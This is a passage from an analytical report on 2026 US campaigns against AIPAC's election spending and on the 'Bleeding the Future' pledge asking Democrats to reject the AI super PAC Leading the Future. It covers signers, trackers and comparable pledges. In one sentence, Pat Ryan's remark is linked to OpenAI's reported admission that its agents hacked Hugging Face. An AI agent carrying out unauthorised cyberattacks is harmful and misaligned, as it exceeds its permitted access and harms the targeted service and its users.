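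A few Democrats changed their position on weapons for Israel but remained open to AIPAC's support. Adam Smith of Washington supported halting some arms sales but said he would welcome support from AIPAC's members, according to The Forward's *AIPAC is targeting candidates who want to condition aid to Israel*. Dan Goldman of New York gave up corporate PAC money, including AIPAC's, but accepted AIPAC's endorsement.

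Foushee still faced attacks over AIPAC after swearing off its contributions. When she ran against Allam again in 2026, the Working Families Party told donors that Allam was "up against AIPAC and crypto billionaires." Foushee won by less than one percentage point, after winning by more than nine in 2022.

### Tom Malinowski in New Jersey

UDP's most criticised intervention of 2026 was against Tom Malinowski, a Democrat and former congressman who supported Israel. He was running in the special primary on 5 February in New Jersey's 11th district, held to fill the seat of Mikie Sherrill, who had become governor. Malinowski had a largely pro-Israel voting record but was open to conditions on military aid. "That's not a pro-Israel position," UDP's spokesman, Patrick Dorton, told The New York Times (Michigan Public, 2026).

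UDP spent $2.3 million against Malinowski. Its ads did not mention Israel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but attacked him for undisclosed stock trades and for a 2019 vote on a bipartisan bill that included money for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He lost, and UDP had helped elect Analilia Mejia, a progressive organiser who has called Netanyahu a war criminal and whose views were much further from UDP's than his. *Malinowski concedes NJ-11 primary to Mejia* (Fox, 2026) reported that Mejia led by 889 votes when he conceded, with 29.1 per cent to his 27.7 per cent.

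Malinowski believed the ads had a major effect. He had won the early vote comfortably but lost among people who voted on election day, and some voters had asked him, "Are you MAGA? Are you for ICE?", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The gap between early and election-day voters is weak evidence, because Mejia's supporters may have preferred to vote on election day. But the result would have been reversed if 445 people had changed their minds, and $2.3 million of advertising could easily have persuaded that many.

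AIPAC had a rationale for attacking Malinowski rather than Mejia. Dorton said UDP would focus on stopping both Israel's detractors and candidates who wanted conditions on aid. If a pro-Israel moderate can support conditions and win, other moderates have less reason not to support them. But Ron Kampeas, a former bureau chief at the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, told Michigan Public that by 2026 conditioning aid was "a centrist position". The attack therefore angered Democrats who had not objected to AIPAC before. Malinowski promised to oppose any candidate AIPAC backed in the district's June primary.

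Malinowski's defeat did not deter Sue Altman, who had run as a pro-Israel candidate in 2024 and was now running in the neighbouring 12th district. In leaked audio, she said she would be at least as far left as Malinowski on aid to Israel, and that she expected AIPAC to spend against her for it.

UDP did not openly back anyone in the New Jersey race, so no candidate suffered for having AIPAC's support. AIPAC's own conduct hurt it. The Michigan primary six months later is a better test of whether AIPAC's support had become a liability.

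### Haley Stevens in Michigan

Stevens, whom AIPAC had helped against Levin, ran in 2026 for retiring Senator Gary Peters's seat. UDP spent $30 million supporting her, more than seven times what AIPAC had spent on her 2022 race. Other groups also spent heavily for her. Cappelletti and Ganun (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, put outside spending on her side at more than $50 million, while Valdez (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed Beats the Democratic Establishment and AIPAC in Michigan*, put it at about $60 million.

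She opposed any conditions on military aid to Israel, while El-Sayed, a former public health official, wanted to end the aid. In the last month, UDP filled television, streaming services and mailboxes with attacks on him. It used his past remarks about Michelle Obama and Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, to accuse him of misogyny, and portrayed him as a terrorist sympathiser. Valdez, writing for The Intercept, considers this a misrepresentation of what he had said.

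El-Sayed made the spending an issue. He was already campaigning to get corporate money out of politics, and he held up Stevens as an example of its dangers. UDP's ads could damage him, but every large ad purchase also gave him more evidence for his argument. Elliott thinks the money helped El-Sayed portray Stevens as a mouthpiece for her donors (*The Winners and Losers From Michigan's High-Stakes Senate Primary*, 2026).

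El-Sayed won the primary on 4 August by 14,893 votes out of about 1.5 million. With nearly all the votes counted, he had 48.5 per cent to Stevens's 47.5 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abdul el Sayed defeats Haley Stevens in Michigan Senate primary*. So about 700,000 people voted for Stevens after months of hearing who was paying for her ads. Most polls in the preceding weeks had pointed to a more comfortable win for El-Sayed. They may have been wrong, or UDP's ads may have taken more votes from him than his attacks on AIPAC gained.

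The margin was so small that several other things could have decided the race. Elliott points to Stevens's weaknesses as a candidate and to anger at the party establishment, which preferred her. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, made last-minute calls to more than 13,000 households, where about 29,000 people had received postal ballots, and to another 19,000 infrequent voters. A third candidate, Mallory McMorrow, withdrew too late to come off the ballot and still received about 61,000 votes. She told Michigan Public (2026) that her supporters had split almost evenly between the other two candidates, so her presence on the ballot probably did not change the winner.

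The result shows that $30 million was not enough to defeat El-Sayed, a claim AIPAC's opponents could not have made after 2024. AIPAC promised to oppose him again in November, according to PBS, and Republicans had preferred to face him rather than Stevens. He beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, as Michigan Public's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026) reported.

Attacks on AIPAC had mixed results. Axios found that by late May, progressives such as Mejia and Daniel Biss of Illinois had used the tactic successfully, but AIPAC had won several other primaries, partly by spending through groups with unfamiliar names. In Kentucky, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, openly attacked the pro-Israel groups that spent nearly $8 million against him, and he lost. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, doubted that many voters cared about super PACs and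 said politicians "like the romanticism" of thinking they do.

### How much was the campaign, and how much was Gaza

Andrabi, of Justice Democrats, called AIPAC's toxicity "a direct result" of organising by coalitions like Reject AIPAC. That claim is hard to accept in full, given the dates. The Pew figures below come from Axios and the Gallup figures from The Forward.

| Date | Event or poll |
|---|---|
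| 2022 | 53 per cent of Democrats view Israel unfavourably (Pew) |
| July 2023 | IfNotNow launches its campaign |
| November 2023 | 36 per cent of Democrats approve of Israel's war in Gaza (Gallup) |
| March 2024 | The Reject AIPAC coalition forms |
| Summer 2024 | Bowman and Bush lose their primaries |
| Summer 2025 | Gallup finds Democratic approval of the war at 8 per cent; McGarvey, Foushee and Ross refuse AIPAC's money |
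| Spring 2026 | 80 per cent of Democrats view Israel unfavourably (Pew) |

The campaign had existed for two years before this group of past beneficiaries gave up AIPAC's money. In 2024, AIPAC won its two biggest fights even though the coalition and its pledge were already in place. The group refused the money after reports of starvation in Gaza and a collapse in Democratic approval of the war. Without that collapse, the campaign would probably have remained limited to the party's left.

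Public opinion only partly explains why AIPAC's support became a liability. Democrats who had turned against the war could have voted against arms sales and kept AIPAC's money, as Smith was prepared to do. Organisers wanted politicians to refuse the money, a simple demand that voters could make without following votes in Congress and that politicians could meet quickly. Moulton, for example, could refuse it and still call himself a friend of Israel.

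AIPAC also contributed to its own troubles. Kampeas traces part of the friction to AIPAC's campaign against Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran and its endorsements of Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 election. Ken Toltz, who once worked for AIPAC, thinks the group's election spending itself damaged it. He told Michigan Public that before the 2022 election cycle, at most one person in a thousand would have known what AIPAC was. Its victories made it famous, even though its ads rarely mentioned Israel.

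These polls measure views of Israel and the war, not of AIPAC, so they cannot show how many Democrats would reject an otherwise appealing candidate because AIPAC supported her. The change is smaller among Americans generally. In February 2026, 41 per cent told Gallup that they sympathised more with the Palestinians and 36 per cent more with the Israelis. It was the first Palestinian lead in more than 20 years of Gallup polling on the question. The smaller change among the general public helps explain why a tactic that worked in Democratic primaries did not save Massie in a Republican one.

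### AIPAC's defence and the charge of antisemitism

AIPAC denies that it is a Republican group meddling in Democratic primaries. When the Reject AIPAC coalition launched, AIPAC spokesman Marshall Wittman said no other independent contributor gave Democratic candidates more than the group's PAC, which had supported almost half the members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to The Forward's *‘Reject AIPAC’ launches to counter pro-Israel spending in 2024*. He added that UDP had helped elect progressives who defeated "anti-Israel" opponents. In March 2026, after presidential hopefuls distanced themselves from AIPAC, the group said that millions of Democrats support a strong relationship with Israel and that excluding them was wrong and undemocratic, according to a Times of Israel item reposted by Isreal Headline News (2026).

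Dorton objects that left-wing candidates single out AIPAC and "literally [do] not mention any other organization". Booker made a similar point before the midterms, saying that Iranian Americans, Turkish Americans and other ethnic groups also bundle donations but that AIPAC attracts far more criticism (ScheerPost, 2026). His own refusal of PAC money applied to PACs generally, so it did not single out AIPAC.

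Campaigners can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that few groups spend on AIPAC's scale in Democratic primaries, and that the same progressives attack the crypto and AI industries. They also accuse AIPAC of hiding its purpose. Elliott cites a New York Times analysis which found that six of 109 AIPAC ads since April 2022 mentioned Israel. A Sunrise Movement organiser argued in a 2022 essay in The Nation, *AIPAC’s Dangerous New Antidemocratic Project*, that AIPAC avoids the subject because voters do not choose candidates on it. But many super PACs advertise on whatever issue is likely to work, so the complaint applies to super PACs in general.

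The accusation of antisemitism is more serious. Van Jones, a Democratic political analyst, told Michigan Public that people can criticise AIPAC and Israel as much as they like, but that it is false to call an American organisation a front for a foreign government. He thinks the claim revives the old slander that Jews are not loyal to their own country. Critics also accused Turner of antisemitism when she blamed her 2021 defeat on "evil money" that had "manipulated" the election, wording they heard as a stereotype about Jews.

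Track AIPAC has drawn the most criticism. Jewish Insider reports that it has targeted individual Jewish donors whose ties to pro-Israel organisations were distant or long past, a practice critics say stigmatises Jewish participation in politics. The group also endorsed a Texas candidate and withdrew its support only after her antisemitic views became national news. Khanna was the first politician to sign Track AIPAC's "PEACE Pledge", which rejects AIPAC and similar groups, along with money they route through intermediaries. The Bay Area Jewish Coalition said afterwards that his rhetoric was hurting Jews in his district. It had told him of antisemitic attacks on children there.

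Khanna's campaign replied that the pledge let him accept support from J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, and from individual pro-Israel donors. Other campaigners point out that Jews helped found the movement. IfNotNow started it, and Jewish Voice for Peace Action and Jews for Racial and Economic Justice joined the coalition. The Nation's *A Statement From Jewish Americans Opposing AIPAC* introduced an open letter by noting that Jews "have never been a monolith". IfNotNow says AIPAC endangers Jews by supporting Republicans who have promoted the Great Replacement theory, a racist and antisemitic conspiracy theory about immigration.

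These replies are a better defence of the coalition's pledge than of Track AIPAC's treatment of donors. The pledge concerns an organisation that chose to enter elections, and candidates can refuse its money for the same reasons they would refuse the NRA's. Publicising a private citizen's old connection to a Jewish organisation is different, because it invites suspicion of someone who may have donated for unrelated reasons. Having Jewish members makes it harder to describe a movement's opposition to AIPAC as opposition to Jews, but it does not make the movement immune to antisemitism.

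### What an AI campaign would need

A campaign against LTF would avoid the particular danger of antisemitism that came with opposing AIPAC. To have a similar effect, it would need most of the conditions that helped AIPAC's opponents:

- Democratic voters would have to dislike the donor's cause strongly enough to change their votes. Gaza was in the news for years and produced that intensity.
- Voters would have to recognise the donor's name, or learn it quickly. AIPAC became well known only after several cycles of spending.
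- Organisers would need public records that tie the money to particular politicians. With AIPAC they could often cite contributions to a campaign, while LTF's filings show only what it spent on a candidate's behalf.
- Candidates would need a believable way to refuse, which is harder when disavowal is the only one open to them.
- Democrats who are undecided about the issue would need another reason to object, as AIPAC's Republican donors and endorsements gave them.
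- Opponents in primaries would have to use the money against its beneficiaries and sometimes win, so that other candidates start to fear the association.
- The campaign would need time. More than two years passed between IfNotNow's launch and the refusals of August 2025, and LTF itself was only a year old when Casar made his prediction.

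## The pledge to refuse Leading the Future's support and who signed it

The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's chatbot, started a campaign called Bleeding the Future, which asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future (LTF). The pledge is the equivalent of the Reject AIPAC pledge for LTF's opponents. By mid-September 2026, the signers included a senator and two members of the House. Signing requires little of most politicians, because super PACs cannot give to candidates anyway and the short pledge does not specify what signers must do if LTF buys ads supporting them.

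### From a boycott to a pledge

The boycott began in early 2026 among critics of the Trump administration and its immigration raids. According to Futurism, they objected to Greg Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. and to ICE's use of a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. *Raving Against the Machine*, psstpsst's interview with the organisers, says the boycott has mobilised over four million people. That figure seems to come from the campaign and is not OpenAI's count of cancelled accounts.

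Other groups had already asked some Democrats to refuse LTF's support. On 15 April Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for tighter rules on big technology companies, published a letter to five Democrats whom LTF had endorsed, including Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. The groups behind the letter told the five to choose between the public and "a Trump-aligned industry". Three weeks later LTF endorsed more Democrats, including Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

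The April letter went to people who had Leading the Future's support and would have lost something by giving it up. Any politician can sign a pledge, which makes it easier to promote, but it attracts people the super PAC would never have helped.

The QuitGPT organisers assembled more than 50 groups for their campaign, *Bleeding the Future*. Its website lists End Citizens United, Indivisible, Sunrise Movement, the Young People's Alliance, Third Act, Mijente and Make the Road among them. Few of these groups work mainly on AI. Sunrise is a climate group that had also joined the Reject AIPAC coalition, Third Act organises older Americans, and Make the Road and Mijente work with immigrants and Latinos. Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, connected the pledge to immigration, arguing that politicians cannot claim to oppose ICE while benefiting from the AI companies that supply its surveillance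 technology.

QuitGPT concentrates on Leading the Future (LTF) because it is the largest AI super PAC and because some of Trump's biggest donors fund it. Those donors give Democrats with no firm view on AI regulation another reason to object to LTF, just as AIPAC's Republican donors gave Democrats a reason to object to AIPAC. "There's no higher priority than making LTF toxic," the organisers write, using the same word as Casar.

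They also got around LTF's obscurity by linking it to a product voters know. The website describes the super PAC as built by "ChatGPT & Palantir". This is memorable but misleading, and further down the page QuitGPT attributes LTF to individuals: Brockman, Joe Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen.

The campaign probably went public in the summer. Representative Pat Ryan of New York, who called himself one of the first to sign the pledge, mentioned AI models that "commit felony-level cyberattacks", apparently referring to OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

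### What signers promise to reject

QuitGPT describes the commitment as "a simple pledge: REJECT Leading the Future". That wording leaves the signer to decide much of what rejecting LTF involves. She would clearly break the pledge if she advertised LTF's endorsement, but it is less clear what she owes her supporters when LTF runs ads for her. She might have to denounce the ads or only avoid thanking LTF.

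Taken literally, the pledge would also leave out nearly everything LTF funds, because its affiliates buy the ads. Axios reported that in the first quarter of 2026 LTF sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and another $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. The pledge would have little effect unless it covered these affiliates, and QuitGPT's complaint that LTF is buying elections makes sense only if their spending counts as LTF's.

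But the ads carry the names of LTF's affiliates, and LTF can add new affiliates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that one affiliate, Building the Future, spent $400,000 in South Carolina in October to support Darline Graham. A candidate who had promised in August to reject LTF could truthfully say she had never heard of Building the Future.

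The signers describe the promise differently. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wants to reject "every penny" from LTF and from the "MAGA tech oligarchs" who fund it. Casar speaks of rejecting support from billionaires. Under either description, a signer should also return personal cheques from people such as Andreessen and Brockman. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a House candidate in Los Angeles, mentions only the super PAC's money.

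QuitGPT's public petition on Action Network, *No AI money in politics*, is more specific. People who sign it tell their politicians to reject all funding from LTF and to "publicly condemn" its attempts to undermine laws that protect Americans from AI. A candidate can meet the second demand even if LTF spends nothing on her race, and a reporter can check whether she has. That demand goes further than disavowing LTF's support, because she would also have to condemn its agenda.

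The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it. It also covers only Leading the Future, so a signer can welcome ads from Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs. Some of the pledge's supporters object to AI money more broadly. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group, warned on the campaign's website against letting elections become "proxy wars between AI companies". Singling out Leading the Future probably made the coalition easier to build, because groups could unite against Andreessen without agreeing about Anthropic.

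### Who signed

The website listed these five politicians, all Democrats, by 16 September 2026.

| Signer | Office or race | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Markey | US senator, Massachusetts | Congress will not pass his AI civil rights and youth privacy bills unless politicians reject LTF's money |
| Greg Casar | US representative, Texas's 35th district | Democrats should side with the people against AI billionaires |
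| Pat Ryan | US representative, New York's 18th district | LTF's donors care only about profits and are trying to buy elections |
| Angela Gonzales-Torres | House candidate, California's 34th district | LTF's data centre campaign will harm communities like hers, which already has polluted air and water |
| Tom Perriello | House candidate, Virginia's 5th district | Some AI executives are drowning out warnings from the technology's own creators |

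None of them appears to have given up LTF's help. Markey and Casar want the kind of regulation that LTF exists to prevent. LTF does back some Democrats who favour regulation, and Axios noted that Hoyle, Menendez and Torres had all said AI needs rules. But unlike Markey and Casar, those three had not made opposition to the industry part of their politics.

Ryan is the most likely exception. He represents a Hudson Valley district that Republicans have fought hard to win, and an industry that wants allies in both parties might have wanted to help him. It might have wanted to help Perriello, who held his seat until 2011 and was trying to return, for the same reason. But the AI networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the direct spending by LTF and Public First had gone to contested general election races.

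LTF did not punish the signers either. Its super PACs spent money against only one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York, so signing the pledge carried little risk and required little sacrifice.

Gonzales-Torres had the most to gain from the pledge because she was running for the seat of Jimmy Gomez, one of the five Democrats whom Tech Oversight had asked to reject LTF's endorsement. In her statement she said that any elected official who accepts LTF's money "has sided with those profiting off our pain". She did not name Gomez, but voters in the district could infer that she meant him. A challenger in her position can use the pledge to criticize an opponent for having LTF's support, much as progressives had criticized candidates who took AIPAC's money.

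All five had signed two weeks before Casar's appeal of 30 September, so none was responding to it. It is unclear whether he persuaded anyone else to sign. In the statement Johnson quoted, Casar told Democrats to reject AI billionaires' money but did not mention the pledge.

The campaign against AIPAC gained force when politicians who had taken its money, such as Valerie Foushee and Deborah Ross, stopped accepting it. Bleeding the Future would have a comparable success if someone like Torres or Gomez signed the pledge.

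### The two trackers

The pledge has no penalty for breaking it, so it depends on publicity. QuitGPT runs a tracker under the heading "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?" that gives information about LTF and urges visitors to call on their representatives to reject LTF's money. The campaign against AIPAC also combined information with a demand.

The other tracker, AI Money Watch, belongs to Demand Progress, which also supports the pledge. According to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), the site uses FEC filings to show how much LTF has spent in each race, flags the candidates LTF has endorsed, and lets visitors share the results on X and Instagram. In June, according to Common Dreams, the site showed that LTF's affiliates had spent $1.4 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois and $5.7 million on ads against Bores.

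Such a site can identify who paid for an ad while it is still running, because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, and within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election. This is useful when the ad does not mention AI. But LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue campaigns without reporting them as election spending. The site also does not cover the rival AI network, so voters who relied on it would not have learned that Anthropic's allies had helped Foushee.

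Both trackers can also be unfair to candidates. Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress' political arm, said the site shows "which candidates the biggest AI Super PAC is buying". But FEC filings show only that LTF spent money to help a candidate, not that the candidate asked for it, knew about it or promised anything in return. An endorsement is better evidence of a relationship, though a super PAC can endorse a candidate who does not want its support. A fairer tracker would list the amount alongside what each candidate said about LTF's help.

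### How the pledge compares with others

Democrats could already sign several other pledges on money in politics when QuitGPT's organisers began collecting signatures. Some have clearer rules, but most do not apply to super PAC ads.

| Pledge | What signers promise | Applies to super PAC ads? | What happens if they break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding the Future | To reject LTF | Unclear | No stated penalty |
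| No Big Tech Money | To refuse gifts over $200 from the PACs, top executives and lobbyists of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft | No | They have a week to return the gift or lose their place on the list |
| Unrig Washington | To reject corporate PAC money, support a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and work to end dark money | No | No stated penalty |
| AI Pact | To support five policies on AI and data centres | No | No stated penalty |
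| People's Pledge | To give campaign money to charity when outside groups pay for helpful ads | Yes | The payment is itself the penalty |

No Big Tech Money has the most detailed rules for contributions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the executives as each company's chief executive, chief financial officer and next three highest earners. The $200 threshold and the short list of executives leave ordinary tech workers free to donate. A campaign that receives a forbidden gift can return it or give the same amount to a group that fights technology monopolies. The organisers admit they cannot monitor every contribution, so they investigate reports of possible violations.

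These rules are easy to apply because a contribution has a donor, a date and an amount. But they don't cover LTF, because the pledge doesn't apply to independent expenditures. A signer could also take a personal cheque from Brockman or Andreessen, since neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz is among the five companies.

Unrig Washington, a programme of End Citizens United, has grown much larger. End Citizens United campaigns against big money in politics and also belongs to QuitGPT's coalition. Its *Memo* (2026) reports that 204 candidates had joined the programme by 4 May, less than seven months after it began. An earlier pledge against corporate PAC money took nearly two years to reach 150 candidates in the 2018 cycle. Casar joined Unrig Washington and used the programme to argue that politicians serve their donors while families struggle with the cost of housing and health care.

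The pledge to refuse corporate PAC money is popular partly because many signers give up little. Corporate PACs prefer incumbents, who are likely to win and can already vote on legislation, so a challenger usually loses little by refusing their money. End Citizens United reports that Juliana Stratton, a Senate candidate in Illinois, made her refusal the centre of her primary campaign while outside groups spent over $10 million against her. She used their ads as evidence for her argument, as Abdul El-Sayed did with AIPAC's in Michigan. End Citizens United had endorsed her and has an interest in crediting its own programme, but her case shows how a pledge to refuse contributions can help a candidate respond to outside groups' ads, even though the pledge doesn't cover them.

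The AI Pact, which candidates were signing in August 2026, covers policy rather than donors. Signers promise to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, a dividend for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm that models cause. They also promise to oppose tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use for data centres. More than 15 candidates signed it, including Justin Pearson in Tennessee and Will Lawrence in Michigan. Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, was the only non-Democrat.

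A policy pledge doesn't have to define what it means to refuse an ad. It also addresses progressives' stated fear that AI money will change how members of Congress vote. Voters can compare a signer's votes with her promises whether or not LTF helped elect her. But Congress may never vote on a bill that tests those promises, whereas a candidate who signs Bleeding the Future can condemn LTF the same day. A candidate could sign both pledges, which would give voters more to hold her to than either one alone.

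### The People's Pledge

Only the People's Pledge makes candidates pay when an outside group's ad helps them. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Senator Scott Brown, a Republican, agreed to it in their 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. If an outside group ran an ad supporting one of them or attacking the other, the candidate who benefited had to donate half the ad's cost, from campaign funds, to a charity the opponent chose. The candidates could not legally stop outside groups from running ads, so the pledge gave those groups a reason not to.

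The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, credits the agreement with significantly reducing outside spending on ads in that race. Under the version that Democrats revived for 2026, a campaign owes charity 50 per cent of the cost of ads from an ordinary PAC and 75 per cent of the cost of ads from a super PAC. LTF's affiliate had spent about $982,000 to support Torres by June. If he had signed the People's Pledge, his campaign would have owed charity about $737,000.

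Television stations must charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but super PACs get no such discount. A campaign that gives up 75 cents for every dollar a super PAC spends might therefore lose almost as much advertising as it gains, or more, along with control over what the ads say.

Larry Cohen, a former president of the Communications Workers of America, is the main promoter of the revival. He organised an open letter from large Democratic donors asking candidates and state parties to adopt the pledge for primaries. He also objects to progressive super PACs, which he calls "one step forward, three steps back" because they legitimise unlimited spending. Many progressives disagree in practice. In Foushee's 2026 primary, a super PAC formed to offset AIPAC's spending spent over $1 million supporting her opponent, Nida Allam.

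In March 2026 Brad Lander, a former New York City comptroller, signed the pledge and challenged Representative Dan Goldman, his opponent in the Democratic primary for New York's 10th district, to join him. Super PACs had not yet spent anything on the race. Goldman countered by proposing that both candidates "cease all negative messaging" and "publicly denounce super PAC spending". Lander replied that Goldman had shown he was accountable to the "dark money trying to buy this race".

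Goldman's offer was weaker, because a denunciation carries no penalty and the super PAC's ads can continue. But it covered attacks by the candidates themselves, which the People's Pledge does not. Goldman also pointed out that Lander had the support of the Working Families Party, which has a super PAC. A candidate with an outside ally can easily denounce outside money in general, and Lander's best answer to that charge is his willingness to pay a penalty. The American Prospect suggested that raising the subject might deter big donors by making them worry that voters would resent their help.

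Bleeding the Future's demand is closer to Goldman's offer than to Lander's. QuitGPT could strengthen it by adding a payment, but that works best when both candidates agree to it. A candidate who signed alone would lose money whenever LTF helped her, while her opponent could benefit from super PAC ads without paying. Her enemies might even run ads that appeared to support her in order to drain her account.

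She could follow an easier rule on her own by not "red boxing," the common practice of posting public messages that tell super PACs what to say on a candidate's behalf. The practice, named after the boxes around the text, lets candidates guide outside groups without speaking to them. A pledge could forbid it, and anyone could check signers' websites for violations.

Neither rule would have done much about LTF's largest single effort, the $8.2 million it spent on ads opposing Bores. Under the People's Pledge, whoever benefited from the ads would owe charity about $6.2 million, but Bores had several primary rivals, and it would be hard to say which of them had benefited.

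## The Democrats Leading the Future backed and the case against refusing

Refusals would have embarrassed LTF most if they came from Democrats it had already endorsed. In April 2026, advocacy groups asked five of these Democrats to disavow LTF, and in May LTF endorsed three more. None of the eight appears to have refused its support. Val Hoyle of Oregon came closest, but she reversed herself within the week.

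### The April letter

On 15 April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups wrote to five Democratic representatives, asking them to reject LTF's endorsement and refuse help from similar super PACs. The five were Yvette Clarke of New York, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The groups included Friends of the Earth, several organisations that work on children's safety online, and Common Cause, which campaigns against big money in politics.

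Much of the letter was about LTF's donors. It called them Trump's biggest backers and said they were already profiting from government contracts and surveillance work for ICE. It also objected to preemption, which it said would remove state safeguards while "concentrating regulatory authority in Trump's hands". The letter claimed that LTF's mission was to keep Congress from ever passing stronger guardrails. LTF denies this.

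### How the eight Democrats answered

| Representative | Public response to LTF's support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Gomez, Gottheimer, Liccardo and Subramanyam | Had not distanced themselves by mid-May | None known |
| Val Hoyle, Oregon | Distanced herself, then accepted it | Democrats cannot "ignore the industry" |
| Rob Menendez, New Jersey | His office did not reply to a reporter | None |
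| Ritchie Torres, New York | His spokesman did not answer specific questions | None |

The table relies on *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI. The article reported in May that Hoyle would have been the first candidate to publicly distance herself from an LTF endorsement, so the five who received the April letter had not done so in the month after it. It is unclear whether any of them replied to the letter or changed position later.

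When Transformer asked about the endorsement, Hoyle first said that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, later said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when LTF announced it. He added that she did not look for support from groups "that do not advance the common good".

Transformer then asked LTF for comment. Shortly afterwards, Hoyle's office sent a new statement and revised it several times. In the final version, the office said LTF had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation". LTF may have complained to her office before that, but Transformer does not report that it did.

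Hoyle's language on policy also changed. When the White House tried to put preemption into a defence bill in 2025, with LTF's support, she called the attempt "outrageous" and "government overreach". Now she wanted "a broad federal framework based on common sense". She had adopted LTF's description of its goal and left out her earlier objection, though this was not an open reversal, because a federal framework does not have to override state laws. Progressives fear that AI money will have this effect on members of Congress, but a statement to a reporter is weaker evidence of it than a vote would be.

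Walrod also said that before the endorsement Hoyle had filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI, LTF's nonprofit. Candidates can decline to fill out the questionnaire, even though they can't stop LTF's ads. LTF's affiliate Think Big had disclosed $292,419 in spending on ads supporting Hoyle, but Walrod argued that there were "no finances to necessarily reject" because LTF had spent nothing on her. Walrod, a member of Hoyle's staff, may have been confused by the affiliates' names and not known that the two groups were connected.

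Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois state House, showed that a clear refusal was possible when he told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want the support of a state PAC funded by Meta.

### The case for accepting the support

A candidate has no legal power to stop independent ads, so she can reasonably say that refusing them is a symbolic act that annoys a rich organisation without taking any ads off the air.

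She can add that the ads have not changed her views. Axios reported that Hoyle, Menendez and Torres had called for AI regulation, citing privacy, security, jobs and the environment, among other concerns. Hoyle had co-sponsored two bills against AI-generated election misinformation. If LTF spends money to re-elect a supporter of such bills, voters who favour regulation lose nothing unless the money affects how she votes.

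Hoyle also argued that Democrats have to deal with the industry to protect workers, who will be "on the menu" if nobody represents them in the discussions. That is a good reason to negotiate with AI companies but a weaker reason to welcome ads funded by the industry's donors, because Congress can call executives to a hearing whether or not they helped elect anyone.

LTF bases its own case on policy. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said the candidates it supports would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and protects "the safety of kids, users and communities". A Democrat can agree with this without doing the industry a favour, because a national law could protect people in states without AI laws of their own.

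LTF has not endorsed a specific bill, according to Transformer, and its nonprofit has supported the White House's framework. So a Democrat who likes the idea of a national law has little evidence that LTF would accept a strong one. She might also prefer to keep state laws while Trump is president, as the April letter urged.

For more practical reasons, Democratic strategists advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million to spend, according to Futurism's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting. Futurism thinks the party wanted the money for itself, but fear explains the advice at least as well. The Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms* points to LTF's attacks on Alex Bores and notes that few Democrats had "expressly provoked the industry". Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who works at the progressive group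 Groundwork Collaborative, told the newspaper that the money was having "a chilling effect" on campaigns.

The fear of being outspent makes the most sense in a close general election, where a Democrat who drives away an ally may help a Republican win. Republican leaders had shown little interest in regulating AI. The party was already worried about money. Solender (2026) reported in *House Democrats' behind-the-scenes pitch for dues* that Suzan DelBene, who chaired the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), wrote "We need the resources to fight back" as she pressed members to pay their party dues so that Democrats could compete with MAGA Inc.

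But when LTF endorsed Hoyle, she was the strong favourite in a primary for a safe Democratic seat, and her two opponents were also progressives. No Republican would have gained if LTF had withdrawn its ads.

### What refusing money costs a campaign

The best evidence about the burden of refusing comes from Democrats who turn down corporate PAC money. In NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), several of them describe spending 10 to 20 hours a week on fundraising, much of it calling strangers to ask for donations. One House Democrat said anonymously that they had to choose between committee meetings and meetings with donors. Another spent about 40 hours a week on fundraising as a first-time candidate.

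The burden of fundraising is uneven. Pramila Jayapal of Washington, who is well known nationally, spends about two hours a month on fundraising calls because most of her donations come through texts and emails. Ocasio-Cortez pointed out that women, people of color and people from poorer backgrounds often do not know many people who can give thousands of dollars. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, said he did not consider himself morally superior to colleagues with fewer wealthy donors nearby.

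Some members stop refusing corporate money. Emily Randall of Washington refused corporate PAC money in her first race for Congress but began accepting it immediately after she won. She said her seat was safe and her job was now to raise as much as possible for Democrats in harder races. The anonymous member said the party constantly asks for dues, which are "really hard" to pay in full without corporate money.

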